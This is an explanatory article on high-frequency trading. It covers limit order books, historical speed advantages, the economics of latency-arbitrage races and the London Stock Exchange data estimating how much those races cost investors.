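# High-frequency trading: what speed earned, who kept it, and what it shows about the power of fast machines

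## How electronic markets work and where speed enters

High-frequency trading (HFT) is computerised trading in which a firm buys and sells for its own account, reacts to new information within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or less, holds what it buys only briefly, and trades in large volume. It took hold in stock and futures markets in the 2000s, as exchanges moved from trading floors to computers. At a roundtable held by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2010, one speaker called the term relatively undefined and said it typically refers to professional traders who trade for their own firm and make a large number of trades a day.

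High-frequency firms mostly made the same kinds of trades that dealers and merchants had made a living from for generations, but much faster. They offered to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, or they bought something in one market while selling it for more in another. Whether a head start of a few milliseconds is worth anything depends on how an exchange matches buyers with sellers.

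### The limit order book

Most electronic exchanges keep a limit order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit Order Books*, put the share of the world's financial markets that use one at more than half. Any trader may add an offer, and it stays on the list until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds three offers to sell and three to buy:

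| Offer | Price | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| C sells | $10.03 | 400 | 10:00:01 |
| B sells | $10.02 | 200 | 10:00:05 |
| A sells | $10.02 | 100 | 10:00:02 |
| D buys | $10.00 | 300 | 10:00:03 |
| E buys | $9.99 | 200 | 10:00:01 |
| F buys | $9.98 | 500 | 10:00:04 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers for a share, say $10.00, and the ask is the lowest price any seller asks, say $10.02. The gap between them, here two cents, is the bid-ask spread. The midpoint, $10.01, is a rough measure of what the share is worth at that moment.

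An order arrives to buy 400 shares at up to $10.03 each. The exchange's computer matches it with the cheapest sellers first. A and B ask the same price, but A's offer arrived three seconds earlier, so A sells first. A sells 100 shares, B sells 200, and C sells the last 100 at $10.03. The buyer pays $4,009, which is $5 more than 400 shares would have cost at the halfway price. C's remaining 300 shares are now the cheapest on offer, and the spread has widened to three cents.

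The rule here is price-time priority, which fills the best-priced orders first and, when prices are equal, the earliest order first. Most exchanges use it, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). If the incoming order had been for only 100 shares, A would have sold everything and B nothing, although both were asking $10.02. B could have got ahead of A only by asking less or arriving sooner.

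If there are too few shares on offer at an acceptable price to fill a buy order, the unfilled part joins the order book. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives the example of a buyer who wants 2,000 Microsoft shares at up to $24.08 each. The buyer gets the 1,700 shares offered at or below that price, and the order for the remaining 300 becomes the new best bid at $24.08. Each trade happens at the price of the standing offer, so the buyer pays less than $24.08 for any shares offered below that price.

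A market order executes at once, while a limit order waits in the book. A limit order may get a better price, but it may never trade. Gould and colleagues therefore read the spread as a measure of how much traders value immediate, certain execution over waiting.

### Liquidity, market making and arbitrage

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 definition, quoted by Gould and colleagues, splits liquidity into tightness, depth and resiliency. In the example, tightness is the two-cent spread, and depth is the 300 shares a buyer could take before the price moved to $10.03. Resiliency is how quickly new offers at $10.02 appear after someone takes the old ones.

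Market makers supply much of this liquidity. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. For example, it makes $2 if it buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02. But the price may fall while it still holds the shares, and some of the people who accept its offers know something it does not. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the standard account of the risk from better-informed traders to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which the spread compensates the market maker for its losses to them.

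Their argument can be simplified to a line of algebra. Let *h* be half the spread, *p* the share of trades in which the other side is better informed, and *L* the error in the halfway price, per share, in those trades. The market maker gains *h* on each share in an ordinary trade and loses *L* − *h* on each share in an informed one. It breaks even when (1 − *p*)*h* = *p*(*L* − *h*), which simplifies to *h* = *pL*. If one trade in ten is informed and the halfway price is wrong by ten cents in those trades, the market maker needs a half-spread of one cent, or a full spread of two cents, to break even.

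Speed affects *p*. A market maker that can cancel its offers soon after news arrives loses to fewer informed traders. It can then quote a narrower spread than its rivals and still break even, or quote the same spread and keep the difference. A slower market maker has to quote a wider spread or lose money, partly because faster firms race to trade against its out-of-date offers.

The other main strategy is arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or a close equivalent, where it is more expensive. Modern markets offer many opportunities for this. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade the same US stocks, so when a price changes on one, it briefly differs from the prices on the others. The prices of related assets can also diverge briefly.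 When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago, the prices of funds that track the index take a moment to follow.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) divides HFT strategies into four groups: market making, arbitrage, "structural" strategies and "directional" strategies. Structural strategies exploit features of how the market is built, such as a venue's use of out-of-date prices, while directional strategies bet on where a price will go next. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper on the SEC's website, describes computerised trading during the financial crisis as largely market making and arbitrage. It contrasts this with the crash of 1987, when many programs followed "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fell.

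### The same trades before computers

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a trader called a specialist stood at a fixed post, kept the book of customers' orders in a particular stock, and traded for his or her own account when those orders did not match. In Chicago's futures pits, independent traders shouted or signalled their buying and selling prices, and many tried to end the day holding no position. Both were market makers in the sense just given, and both earned their income from the spread.

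Trading on faster news is at least as old, and one case from the 1840s is well documented. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) records that a Philadelphia broker set up a chain of signalling stations in 1840 to carry stock prices and lottery information between Philadelphia and New York. *Old Wires and New Waves* (Harlow, 1936) describes what appears to be the same line and quotes the Philadelphia *Public Ledger* of 7 January 1846 on how it worked. Operators raised boards on a pole in agreed positions, or coloured lamps at night, and news travelled between the cities in about ten minutes. A speculator who learned this way that a stock had risen in New York could buy it from Philadelphians who had not yet heard. The newspaper reported that people had blamed the line's users for "many mysterious movements" in the local stock and produce market.

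Accounts of these signals differ on the details. Marginal Revolution's *Communicating stock prices, circa 1830* (2004) quotes a popular history by John Steele Gordon that dates the signalling to the 1830s and says it took about thirty minutes. The *Ledger*'s figure dates from closer to the event, though it may repeat the owners' boast. In either case, the advantage came from beating the mail, and it ended when Samuel Morse's electric telegraph began delivering the news sooner, even though the boards and lamps were as fast as before. Field dates the broker's exit to 1845, and the equipment sold for about $3,000.

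Latency is the delay between a signal, such as a price change, and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange. Relative latency is a firm's speed rank among its rivals. A ten-minute latency that was excellent in 1840 was useless by 1846 because rivals had become faster.

The gap that speculators had exploited closed once everyone had the telegraph. According to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, wheat and corn prices in Buffalo ran four days behind New York's in 1846, but the two cities' prices moved together after a telegraph link in 1848. Field concludes that the first people to get market data gained far more than society did once everyone had access. Governments could also close the gap, or at least decide who used it. France allowed a private line to carry Paris exchange prices to Rouen, then shut it down after speculators in Bordeaux corrupted telegraph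 operators to get exchange prices early.

The businesses that carried the news and the big exchanges gained the more lasting positions in this episode. Western Union, the American telegraph company, came to hold over 90% of its market and kept roughly 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. Nonnenmacher reports that its lobbyists blocked almost any legislation against it. *The Telegraph as Financial Infrastructure* describes large markets such as the London Stock Exchange pressing for more telegraph links to draw business away from smaller exchanges. Western Union owed its position to patents, mergers and the size of its network as well as to fast messages, so it is only a partial precedent for a trading firm. But it shows that traders who use speed and the companies that sell it to them can end up with very different shares of the proceeds.

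### From floors to screens

According to Aquilina and colleagues, people on trading floors, in pits and at dealing desks still handled the large majority of financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. Within about two decades, nearly all of that had moved to computers. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) describes a shift from voice, gesture and local social dynamics to automated matching of orders one at a time. Aldridge writes that HFT firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. In 2010 the SEC's chairman, Schapiro, said in *Statement on Market Structure Concept Release Before the Commission Open Meeting* that trading had accelerated from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds, while the average trade had shrunk to fewer than 300 shares.

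These units are hard to picture, and the distance that light covers in each of them helps:

| Interval | Length | Distance light travels |
|---|---|---|
| Human reaction to an expected signal | about a quarter of a second | 75,000 km, almost twice round the Earth |
| Millisecond | a thousandth of a second | 300 km |
| Microsecond | a millionth of a second | 300 m |
| Nanosecond | a billionth of a second | 30 cm |

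A person can press a button within a quarter of a second of a light coming on, but needs longer to read a price and decide what to do about it. A computer that responds in ten microseconds can respond 25,000 times in that quarter of a second. At these speeds, even a computer across town is at a disadvantage, because no signal travels faster than light. Trading firms therefore rent space for their computers inside the exchange's own data centre, a practice called colocation.

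Programs react faster than human traders and can also cover more markets. A specialist handled a few stocks and a pit trader usually stood in one pit, while a program can follow thousands of prices on dozens of venues and revise all its offers together. It can also run without rest, which helps in futures and currency markets that trade almost around the clock.

The logic of market making and arbitrage stayed the same. A market maker still hopes to buy at the bid, sell at the ask and avoid better-informed customers, and an arbitrageur still needs two prices that ought to agree and do not. A trader from the 1840s would recognize both strategies, though not the equipment. But machines can trade on price gaps too brief for a person to use, such as one that lasts two milliseconds, and Aldridge cites the economist Maureen O'Hara's argument that fast markets require rethinking the theory of trading.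 The argument that speed creates new strategies has some force for those the SEC calls structural, many of which depend on quirks of electronic venues.

Electronic exchanges also kept rules from the human era, but speed changed their effect. Floor markets had their own versions of price-time priority, as Aquilina and colleagues point out, but nobody could tell which of two brokers had shouted a hundredth of a second sooner. An exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so one always comes first, however small the margin. Traders measured that margin in milliseconds around 2010 and in microseconds, sometimes nanoseconds, by 2021.

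### What would count as lasting advantage

HFT is therefore a fairly clean case for studying how much lasting advantage someone gains by running a known plan far faster than any person could. Durable power means an advantage that outlasts its first source and that its holder can turn into other assets, market position or influence over rules. Large profits in a good year would not be enough to show this. Four measures help to judge whether speed produced durable power.

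- The size of the gain. The usual figure is net trading revenue, a firm's gains from trading before most operating costs. It overstates profit, since fast equipment and the people who build it are expensive, and it mixes what speed earned with what capital, better pricing models and sheer scale earned.
- The share that the fastest firms kept. Competition can pass the gain on to investors as narrower spreads, and exchanges and network owners can charge for access to speed. The *Ledger* supposed that the speculators of the 1840s had paid the owners of the semaphore line well.
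- Persistence, meaning how long the same firms stayed in front and whether the income survived once rivals caught up. The Philadelphia broker's lead lasted about five years.
- Conversion into something that would survive the loss of the lead, such as capital, customers, other lines of business or a say in how regulators write the rules. Western Union managed this for decades, while the semaphore's owners finished with a $3,000 sale of equipment.

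## How being first earns money

Speed pays most directly when a price changes in one place while offers based on the old price still stand somewhere else. Traders call such an offer a stale quote. Latency arbitrage, or sniping, means trading against a stale quote before its owner can cancel it.

### One race between Chicago and New York

The S&P 500 future trades in Chicago, while SPY, a fund that tracks the index, trades in New York at about a tenth of the index's level. A rise in one should bring a matching rise in the other. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) gives an example from 9 August 2011. At 1:51:39.59 p.m., the future jumped by about 2.5 index points, worth 25 cents on a share of SPY. SPY's price had not yet moved.

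Suppose a market maker in New York was offering 5,000 shares of the fund at $112.40 just then. The shares were now worth about $112.65, but news of the jump still had to reach New York. Light takes roughly 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. By 2013 the fastest microwave links took about 4.25 milliseconds one way, and the straightest fibre-optic cable took 6.5. A firm that relied on the cable would have learned of the jump after its rivals had finished acting on it.

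When the news arrives, every fast firm's computer calculates that the offer is now too low. The market maker's computer sends the exchange a message to replace the offer with a higher one. The other firms' computers send orders to buy at $112.40. If one of those orders reaches the exchange before the market maker's message, the firm that sent it buys 5,000 shares at 25 cents below their value. It sells the equivalent amount of futures in Chicago and locks in about $1,250, less trading costs, with very little risk. The market maker loses the same amount.

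A three-millisecond lead is worth something because an offer at the wrong price is briefly available, and the first trader to reach it can take it. Nobody in this race had researched a company or formed a view of the economy. Budish (2023) points out in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that companies publish earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, and do so when the market is closed, so a lead this short cannot be worth much for understanding businesses.

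### Why a tie still has a winner

Being first can still earn money after every firm has bought the same equipment. Suppose ten firms own identical computers in the same data centre and receive the news from Chicago at the same instant. One owns the stale quote and sends a cancellation, and the other nine send orders to buy. All ten messages reach the exchange at the same time.

The exchange's computer still handles the ten messages one at a time, and only the first one matters. Because the firms are equally fast, chance decides the order. The cancellation comes first in one race out of ten, and in the other nine the market maker sells at the old price. With *N* equally fast firms, the market maker loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 50% against one rival, 90% against nine and 99% against ninety-nine.

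A faster machine does not help the market maker if the other firms buy the same one. All ten would arrive sooner, and the market maker's chance of being first would stay the same.

In the standard account of the spread, a market maker loses to people who know more than it does. Here it loses even though it learns that its quote is wrong at the same moment as everyone else. In *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim distinguish between profits from private information, which economists expect, and profits from news that everyone receives at once, which an efficient market is not supposed to offer. Budish and colleagues blame the matching rule. If an exchange collected all the messages that arrived within a short interval and held an auction, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise to about $112.65.

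### How large the prize is

The published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) puts this reasoning into a small model. It has one security, whose true value is visible to everyone and jumps at random moments. Investors with no special information arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one unit. Trading firms are always present, and each can either quote prices or wait to snipe. Any firm can turn the security into cash at its true value at no cost.

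These conditions are deliberately as favorable to the market as possible. The market maker runs no risk from holding stock and faces no better-informed traders, so sniping is the only reason ordinary competition does not shrink the spread to zero.

Let investors arrive at rate *a* and price jumps of size *J* at rate *b*. The spread is *s*, and *N* firms each pay *c* per unit of time for speed, a cost that covers engineers as well as machines and lines. The market maker collects half the spread from each investor, or *a*·*s*/2 per unit of time. When the value jumps by more than half the spread, whoever snipes the stale quote gains *J* − *s*/2. (A smaller jump starts no race, since even the stale quote is then no bargain.) The market maker loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of these races, so quoting earns it

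*a*·*s*/2 − *b*·(*J* − *s*/2)·(*N* − 1)/*N*.

A sniper wins one race in *N*, which earns it

*b*·(*J* − *s*/2)/*N*.

Any firm can switch between the two jobs, so the spread moves until they pay equally well. When we set the two expressions equal, *N* drops out:

*a*·*s*/2 = *b*·(*J* − *s*/2).

The market maker escapes being sniped in one race out of *N*. This doesn't appear in the equation because a firm that quotes also gives up its one chance in *N* of sniping somebody else's quote, and the two effects cancel exactly. Budish lets the size of the jumps vary, so the right-hand side becomes an average over the jumps that exceed half the spread.

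A second equation fixes the number of firms. Each firm earns an equal share of the prize, and new firms enter until that share only just covers the cost of speed:

*a*·*s*/2 = *N*·*c*.

For example, if we measure time in minutes and prices in cents, and set *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *J* = 10, then nine investors and one ten-cent jump arrive every ten minutes on average. The half-spread that solves the first equation is 1 cent, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × (10 − 1). Although nobody here is better informed, the arithmetic is the same as for losses to better-informed traders.

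The prize is therefore 0.9 cents a minute, which supports ten firms if speed costs each of them 0.09 cents a minute. The market maker takes in 0.9 cents from investors, loses 0.81 to snipers and keeps 0.09. Each of the nine snipers also makes 0.09. All ten firms spend their 0.09 on speed and break even.

Competition holds the half-spread at one cent. If the market maker charged two, quoting would earn 1.08 cents a minute and sniping 0.08, so one of the snipers would undercut it. At half a cent, the market maker would lose about 0.4 cents a minute and widen its quote or stop quoting.

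Now let the price of equipment change:

| Cost of speed per firm (cents a minute) | Firms | Chance that the market maker loses a race | Half-spread (cents) | Total spending on speed (cents a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 5 | 80% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.045 | 20 | 95% | 1 | 0.9 |

When the cost of speed halves, twice as many firms buy it, but their total spending and the spread investors pay do not change. Absolute speed does not appear in either equation, so both amounts are the same whether firms race in milliseconds or nanoseconds.

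The prize depends on how often prices jump. If jumps came twice as often, the half-spread would rise to about 1.8 cents and the prize to about 1.6 cents a minute. Fast firms should therefore earn more in a turbulent year than in a calm one, even if nobody's equipment changes.

### Who pays for the race

The 0.9 cents a minute comes from investors, who each buy for one cent more than the security is worth or sell for one cent less. The trading firms collect this money and then pay it to whoever sells them speed. According to Budish, the prize, the spending on speed and the cost to investors are all equal.

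Budish and colleagues argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than they were before electronic trading. Their argument is compatible with computers having made trading much cheaper overall.

Sniping also makes large trades expensive. Suppose the market maker considers offering a second share at each price, and only a third of investors want two. Snipers will take both shares whenever the quote goes stale, so the second share carries the full risk but brings in only a third of the business. To break even on it, the market maker needs a half-spread *h* that satisfies 0.3*h* = 0.1(10 − *h*), which is 2.5 cents. An investor who wants two shares pays one cent over the true value for the first and 2.5 cents over for the second. Budish and colleagues make the general point that the loss from sniping grows in proportion to the quantity on offer, while the income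 from investors grows more slowly.

The firms would be better off if they could all agree to stay slow. Suppose that only ten firms can compete and that all of them use ordinary equipment at no extra cost. Each wins a tenth of the races and earns 0.09 cents a minute. Then a supplier offers a faster line for 0.05 cents a minute. The first firm to buy it wins every race and earns close to 0.9 until the others respond. A firm that stays slow earns nothing by sniping, and nothing by quoting either, because the 0.9 it takes from investors all goes to the faster firm. So the other nine buy the line too. Each firm again wins a tenth of the races, but after paying for the line it keeps 0.04 instead of 0.09.

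Game theorists call this kind of race for speed a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by spending on speed whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had. This is why no firm can safely stop paying for the race, even though the firms gain nothing from it as a group.

### What the price records show

Budish and colleagues tested this account on exchange records of the future and the fund, time-stamped to the millisecond, from 2005 to 2011. Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices moved together almost perfectly. Over a few milliseconds, the link almost disappeared. The median correlation between their returns in 2011 was 0.09 at ten milliseconds and 0.007 at one millisecond, where 1 would mean that they always moved together and 0 that they moved independently. The same breakdown appeared between the shares of similar companies, such as Home Depot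 and Lowe's. It happens because each security trades in its own order book, and no market mechanism moves two books at once. Prices in one book adjust to a change in the other only when someone acts on that change, and the first to do so makes money.

The authors then looked for moments when a trader could have bought one of the two and sold the other at a profit.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
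| Median life of an opportunity, 2005 | 97 milliseconds |
| Median life of an opportunity, 2011 | 7 milliseconds |
| Median profit per unit traded, 2005 to 2011 | about 0.08 index points, roughly constant |
| Average number of opportunities | about 1,000 a day |
| Estimated value of the trade | about $75 million a year |

The profit figure comes to 0.8 cents per share of the fund. The annual total works out to around $300 per opportunity, so the August example, with its gap of 25 cents a share, was unusually profitable. The paper calls that date an ordinary trading day, but its chart has a scale from 1,090 to 1,170 index points, a range of about 7%. The market was far more volatile than normal that day, although the medians do not depend on it.

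The important result, in the first three rows, is that the opportunities became about fourteen times shorter while each remained worth about as much as before. In most businesses, competition this intense would have reduced the profit on each trade. A firm that could react within 50 milliseconds would have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 and missed it in 2011. The number of opportunities varied from year to year, almost entirely with the market's volatility, as the model implies. The authors conclude that the prize behaves like a constant of the market's design, and that competition only raises the speed needed to win it.

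The $75 million was calculated from price records, which show how much money was available but not which firm took it or what that firm spent to be fast enough. The data cover one pair of securities and stop in 2011, when the median opportunity already lasted close to the 4 milliseconds that light needs for the trip. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later overcame some of these limits by counting races directly in the London Stock Exchange's message records.

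Budish lists dozens of other such pairs, among them gold futures and gold funds, Treasury notes of neighbouring maturities, and currency futures and the currencies themselves. In a simpler case, firms race over a single share that trades on several exchanges. They also race to trade on public announcements, such as those of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

Firms also race when no quote is stale. Exchanges set a minimum price step, usually a cent for US shares. Where competition would push the spread below a cent, firms cannot undercut one another, so they race to be first in the queue.

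### What the result depends on

In the model, firms earn nothing from speed because they are all identical and anyone can join them. Real firms are not identical. If one of the ten could reliably beat the others, it would take the whole 0.9 cents a minute, pay 0.09 cents for its equipment and keep 0.81 cents. Investors would be no better off, because slower market makers would lose every race to this firm and so would still need a half-spread of one cent. The fast firm could quote just inside that and keep the income.

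Free entry matters in a similar way. If limited space in the data centre or a shortage of good engineers restricts the race to five firms, each still paying 0.09 for speed, then each earns 0.18 and keeps half of it. Investors still pay 0.9 in total, but half of that is now profit instead of spending on speed.

So the two assumptions determine how the trading firms and their suppliers divide the money, but have little effect on the total. The zero-profit result is best read as describing where competition among equal firms would end up. The largest trading firms have reported substantial profits, which suggests that they were not competing with equals or that they were earning money from something besides races.

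Assuming that all news is public isolates what speed alone can earn. Real market makers also lose money to traders who have done better research, however fast the market makers' machines are, and make money by forecasting prices better than their rivals. A firm with a better forecast can profit from it until others work out the same thing, which may take seconds or days. Researchers cannot always tell from price records alone whether a winning trade came from speed or from better information, so an estimate of the value of speed depends on separating the two sensibly.

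### When speed protects the market maker

In the model of Budish and colleagues, snipers' investment in speed always cancels out the market maker's. In other economists' models, where some traders are fast and others slow, speed can offer protection.

In the running example, a market maker that loses every race needs a half-spread of one cent to cover its losses. If it canceled in time in half of the races, it would need only about 0.53 cents, before equipment costs. Competition could lead market makers with this ability to pass the saving on to investors.

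Hoffmann (2011), in *A dynamic limit order market with fast and slow traders*, models a market where fast and slow traders arrive one after another. Each can accept a standing offer or post one for the next arrival, and the security's value rises or falls between arrivals. Slow buyers who post high bids pay too much if the value falls, because they cannot withdraw the bids in time. Many therefore bid low and trade only after a fall. In the simplest cases, a low bid finds a seller a quarter of the time and a high bid half of the time, so bidding low prevents some worthwhile trades.

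In Hoffmann's model, a fast trader can change its bid after the value moves, provided that the next trader to arrive is slow. This removes the reason to bid cautiously and increases trade. But fast traders also have a good alternative to accepting other traders' offers, so they hold out for better prices, and slow traders respond by offering more or settling for fewer trades. Slow traders usually end up worse off, unless the arrival of fast ones shifts the whole market into a pattern with more trade. Only relative speed matters, so a market made up entirely of fast traders works exactly like one made up entirely of slow ones. The revised version, Hoffmann (2012), describes speed as a source of market power that sets off a costly arms race.

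Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam (2016) also find that a market maker supplies more liquidity as it gets faster. Their market maker supplies less when prices become volatile, because stale quotes are then more dangerous, but this is when other traders may need liquidity most. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, find that fast firms react so quickly to the trades of people who have done original research that those people have less time to profit from it. Spreads narrow as a result, but fewer people research what a company is worth because the reward is smaller.

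Menkveld and Zoican (2014), in *Need for Speed?*, reach the less favourable conclusion that spreads widen when the exchange itself becomes faster. They divide fast firms into market makers and "bandits", who only snipe. On a faster exchange, these firms act at shorter intervals, and fewer ordinary investors arrive between one turn and the next. A market maker's quote is then more likely to meet a bandit and less likely to meet an investor, so market makers quote a wider spread.

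Their model also gives established firms an advantage. Watching every relevant source of news is expensive, but a market maker that already has a quote in the book can spread the expense over another quote. A newcomer cannot, so the established firm can charge almost as much as the newcomer would have to. On a faster exchange this happens more often, and investors pay for it. Absolute speed therefore matters to investors in this model, but not in that of Budish and colleagues.

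The evidence from two speed upgrades by the exchange company Nasdaq OMX seems contradictory at first. In February 2010, the company introduced colocation and a new trading system in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The new system cut the exchange's latency from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25. Menkveld and Zoican estimate that fast market makers' losses to better-timed traders rose from 0.39 to about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded. The market makers' effective spread, which is the spread on actual trades, widened by 32%, but this didn't cover the extra losses, so their gross profit fell.

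In September 2012 the Stockholm exchange let firms that already rented space in its data centre pay extra for more speed. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015) found in *Trading Fast and Slow* that trading became cheaper afterwards, even for firms with no computers in the data centre. According to their summary of the study, the effective spread fell by 2%, or 8 kronor on a trade of 500,000. The amount somebody could trade without moving the price rose by 8%.

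The most likely explanation for the difference is who became faster. The 2010 upgrade sped up the exchange for snipers and market makers alike. Market makers were the main buyers of the 2012 upgrade, so it probably made them faster than the firms that might have sniped them. That would fit all of the models above, but it is an inference from two events. The Stockholm result is also not a clean test of protection against sniping, because Brogaard and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to faster market makers managing large holdings more easily. These market makers kept quoting good prices on both sides even when they already held a lot of stock.

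Other upgrades have had weaker effects. Menkveld and Zoican cite a study of the German exchange, which found that a cut in latency left spreads unchanged for most shares. They also cite a study of Nasdaq in the United States, which found that a further gain in speed did not change spreads but reduced the number of shares on offer.

*Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, 2026) reconstructed 11,724 large orders from European exchange records for May 2013 and identified who traded against them. For brokers without colocation, costs were nearly 5 basis points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of the order that traded against high-frequency firms taking standing offers. When the high-frequency firms had posted the offers themselves, the same increase was associated with costs more than 3 basis points lower.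 These are correlations, and fast firms may choose to trade aggressively when an order is already going badly. Colocation cut the extra cost of trading against aggressive high-frequency firms by more than half for the brokers' own orders, but by less for their customers' orders.

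## How much the races are worth

Budish and colleagues estimated that a single pair of securities yielded $75 million a year. Valuing all the races in a market requires finding them first, and for years researchers lacked the data to do that. Aquilina and colleagues got that data from the London Stock Exchange. Their study came out as a working paper in 2020 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, and papers written in 2026 still rely on its figures.

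### Finding the losers

An ordinary record of a limit order book lists every change to the book: new offers, cancellations and trades. It omits failed messages because they change nothing. If three firms try to buy at the same stale quote and one succeeds, the record shows a single purchase, identical to one by a pension fund that had no rivals.

The exchange has the failed messages because it has to tell each sender what happened, and its replies identify who lost each race. Snipers mostly use "immediate-or-cancel" orders, which the exchange either fills at once or discards. If the stale quote has already gone, the exchange replies that the order has expired. If a market maker tries to withdraw a quote after somebody has taken it, the exchange replies that it was too late to cancel.

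Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), obtained the messages through the regulator's legal powers. The sample contains about 2.2 billion messages for shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the exchange, over 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. A single clock timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network. That is the right place to judge a race, because a firm's spending on its own speed makes no difference after that point.

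### What counts as a race

In the study, a race has to meet four conditions:

- At least two participants act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them is trying to trade. The others may be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
- They act at the same time.

The last condition is hard to apply, because no two messages arrive at the same instant if the clock is fine enough. Aquilina and colleagues instead asked whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. If a second message arrived before these two times had elapsed, its sender could not have known about the first, and both senders were probably reacting to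 the same earlier news. This window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

Coincidence explains very few of the races. If messages arrived at random, a typical FTSE 100 share would have two of them within 200 microseconds of each other, on the same side of the book, about 1.4 times a day. The paper found 537 races a day.

### Frequency, margins and profits

The 100 largest companies each had about one race a minute. The next 250 averaged 70 a day each, and a quarter of them had hardly any.

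| Measure, FTSE 100 shares unless stated | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 |
| Most common winning margin (all shares) | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin (all shares) | 46 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Total time that races took up, per share | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Average profit per race | about £2, or half a price step per share |
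| Races that showed a loss after one second (all shares) | about 20% |

So more than a fifth of the day's trading happened in less than a twentieth of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the exchange processed the later message first, because it had come in through an entry point that happened to be quicker.

Profit here is the difference between the price in the race and the midpoint ten seconds later. The average gain was 1.2 basis points of the value traded. The median race in a FTSE 100 share made nothing on this measure, while the best tenth each made about £8 or more, so a minority of races produced most of the profit.

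The losing races show that sniping is riskier in practice than in the Chicago example. Some of the losses came from news that arrived after the race, but 8% of races showed a loss throughout the next ten seconds, which suggests that the signal was sometimes wrong. Even so, of the races that made or lost money, about 70% were profitable. By comparison, the chief executive of Virtu, a large high-frequency firm, has said that 51 or 52% of its trades are profitable.

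### Who won, and from whom

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and the top three won 54%. In 85% of races, the first firm to lose was also one of the six. One would expect this if a few firms were about equally fast, chance often decided between them, and everyone else was too slow to compete.

Four of the six were mainly snipers. They won 54% of the races but had posted only 11%, by value, of the offers taken in races. The other two also sniped, but they had posted 31% of these offers. Traders outside the top six had posted the remaining 58%.

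In almost half of the trading in races, a top-six firm took an offer from somebody outside the group. Less than a third of it was between two of the six. In the model of Budish and colleagues, every market maker is fast and races to cancel. The London market looked more like one where fast firms sniped slower ones.

Snipers won about 90% of all races, and slower traders seldom tried to cancel their quotes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50*, report that the top six firms tried to cancel in about 35% of the races that threatened their own quotes, while other traders tried in about 8%. Their best guess is that a slower firm usually learns that its quote has traded before it works out that the quote was stale.

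Once a sniper had taken a quote, its owner's speed made little difference to the loss. Measured ten seconds after the trade, the loss was 1.7 basis points for the top six firms and 1.9 for other traders. Both groups made a small profit on quotes that traded outside races.

### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

The London figures give a rough annual total for one exchange. At £2 a race, 537 races a day in each of 100 shares come to about £27 million over 252 trading days. The study's more exact figure for daily profits in FTSE 100 shares, £105,734, gives almost the same total. Its estimate for the UK is higher, about £60 million a year, because it covers more shares and more venues.

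| What the total covers | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| FTSE 100 shares on the London Stock Exchange | 27 |
| All FTSE 350 shares on the London Stock Exchange | 33 |
| UK shares on all venues | about 60 |

The first two rows multiply the average daily profit in the sample by 252. The third is the paper's own estimate, and much of it comes from venues whose races are not in the data. It scales up London's trading volume using the exchange's share of the market and assumes that races elsewhere cost the same per pound traded.

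The paper calls this cost per pound the "latency arbitrage tax". Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. At the higher rate, someone who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 53p, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000. They pay it through wider spreads, not as a separate fee.

The same figure implies that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%, provided that competition forced market makers to pass on the whole saving. Outside races, investors traded at prices on average about 3.2 basis points worse than the midpoint, and ending the races would remove 0.53 of that. Some spreads could not narrow because they were already one price step wide. "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" argues that market makers would offer more shares at those prices instead, which would still help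 anybody with a large order.

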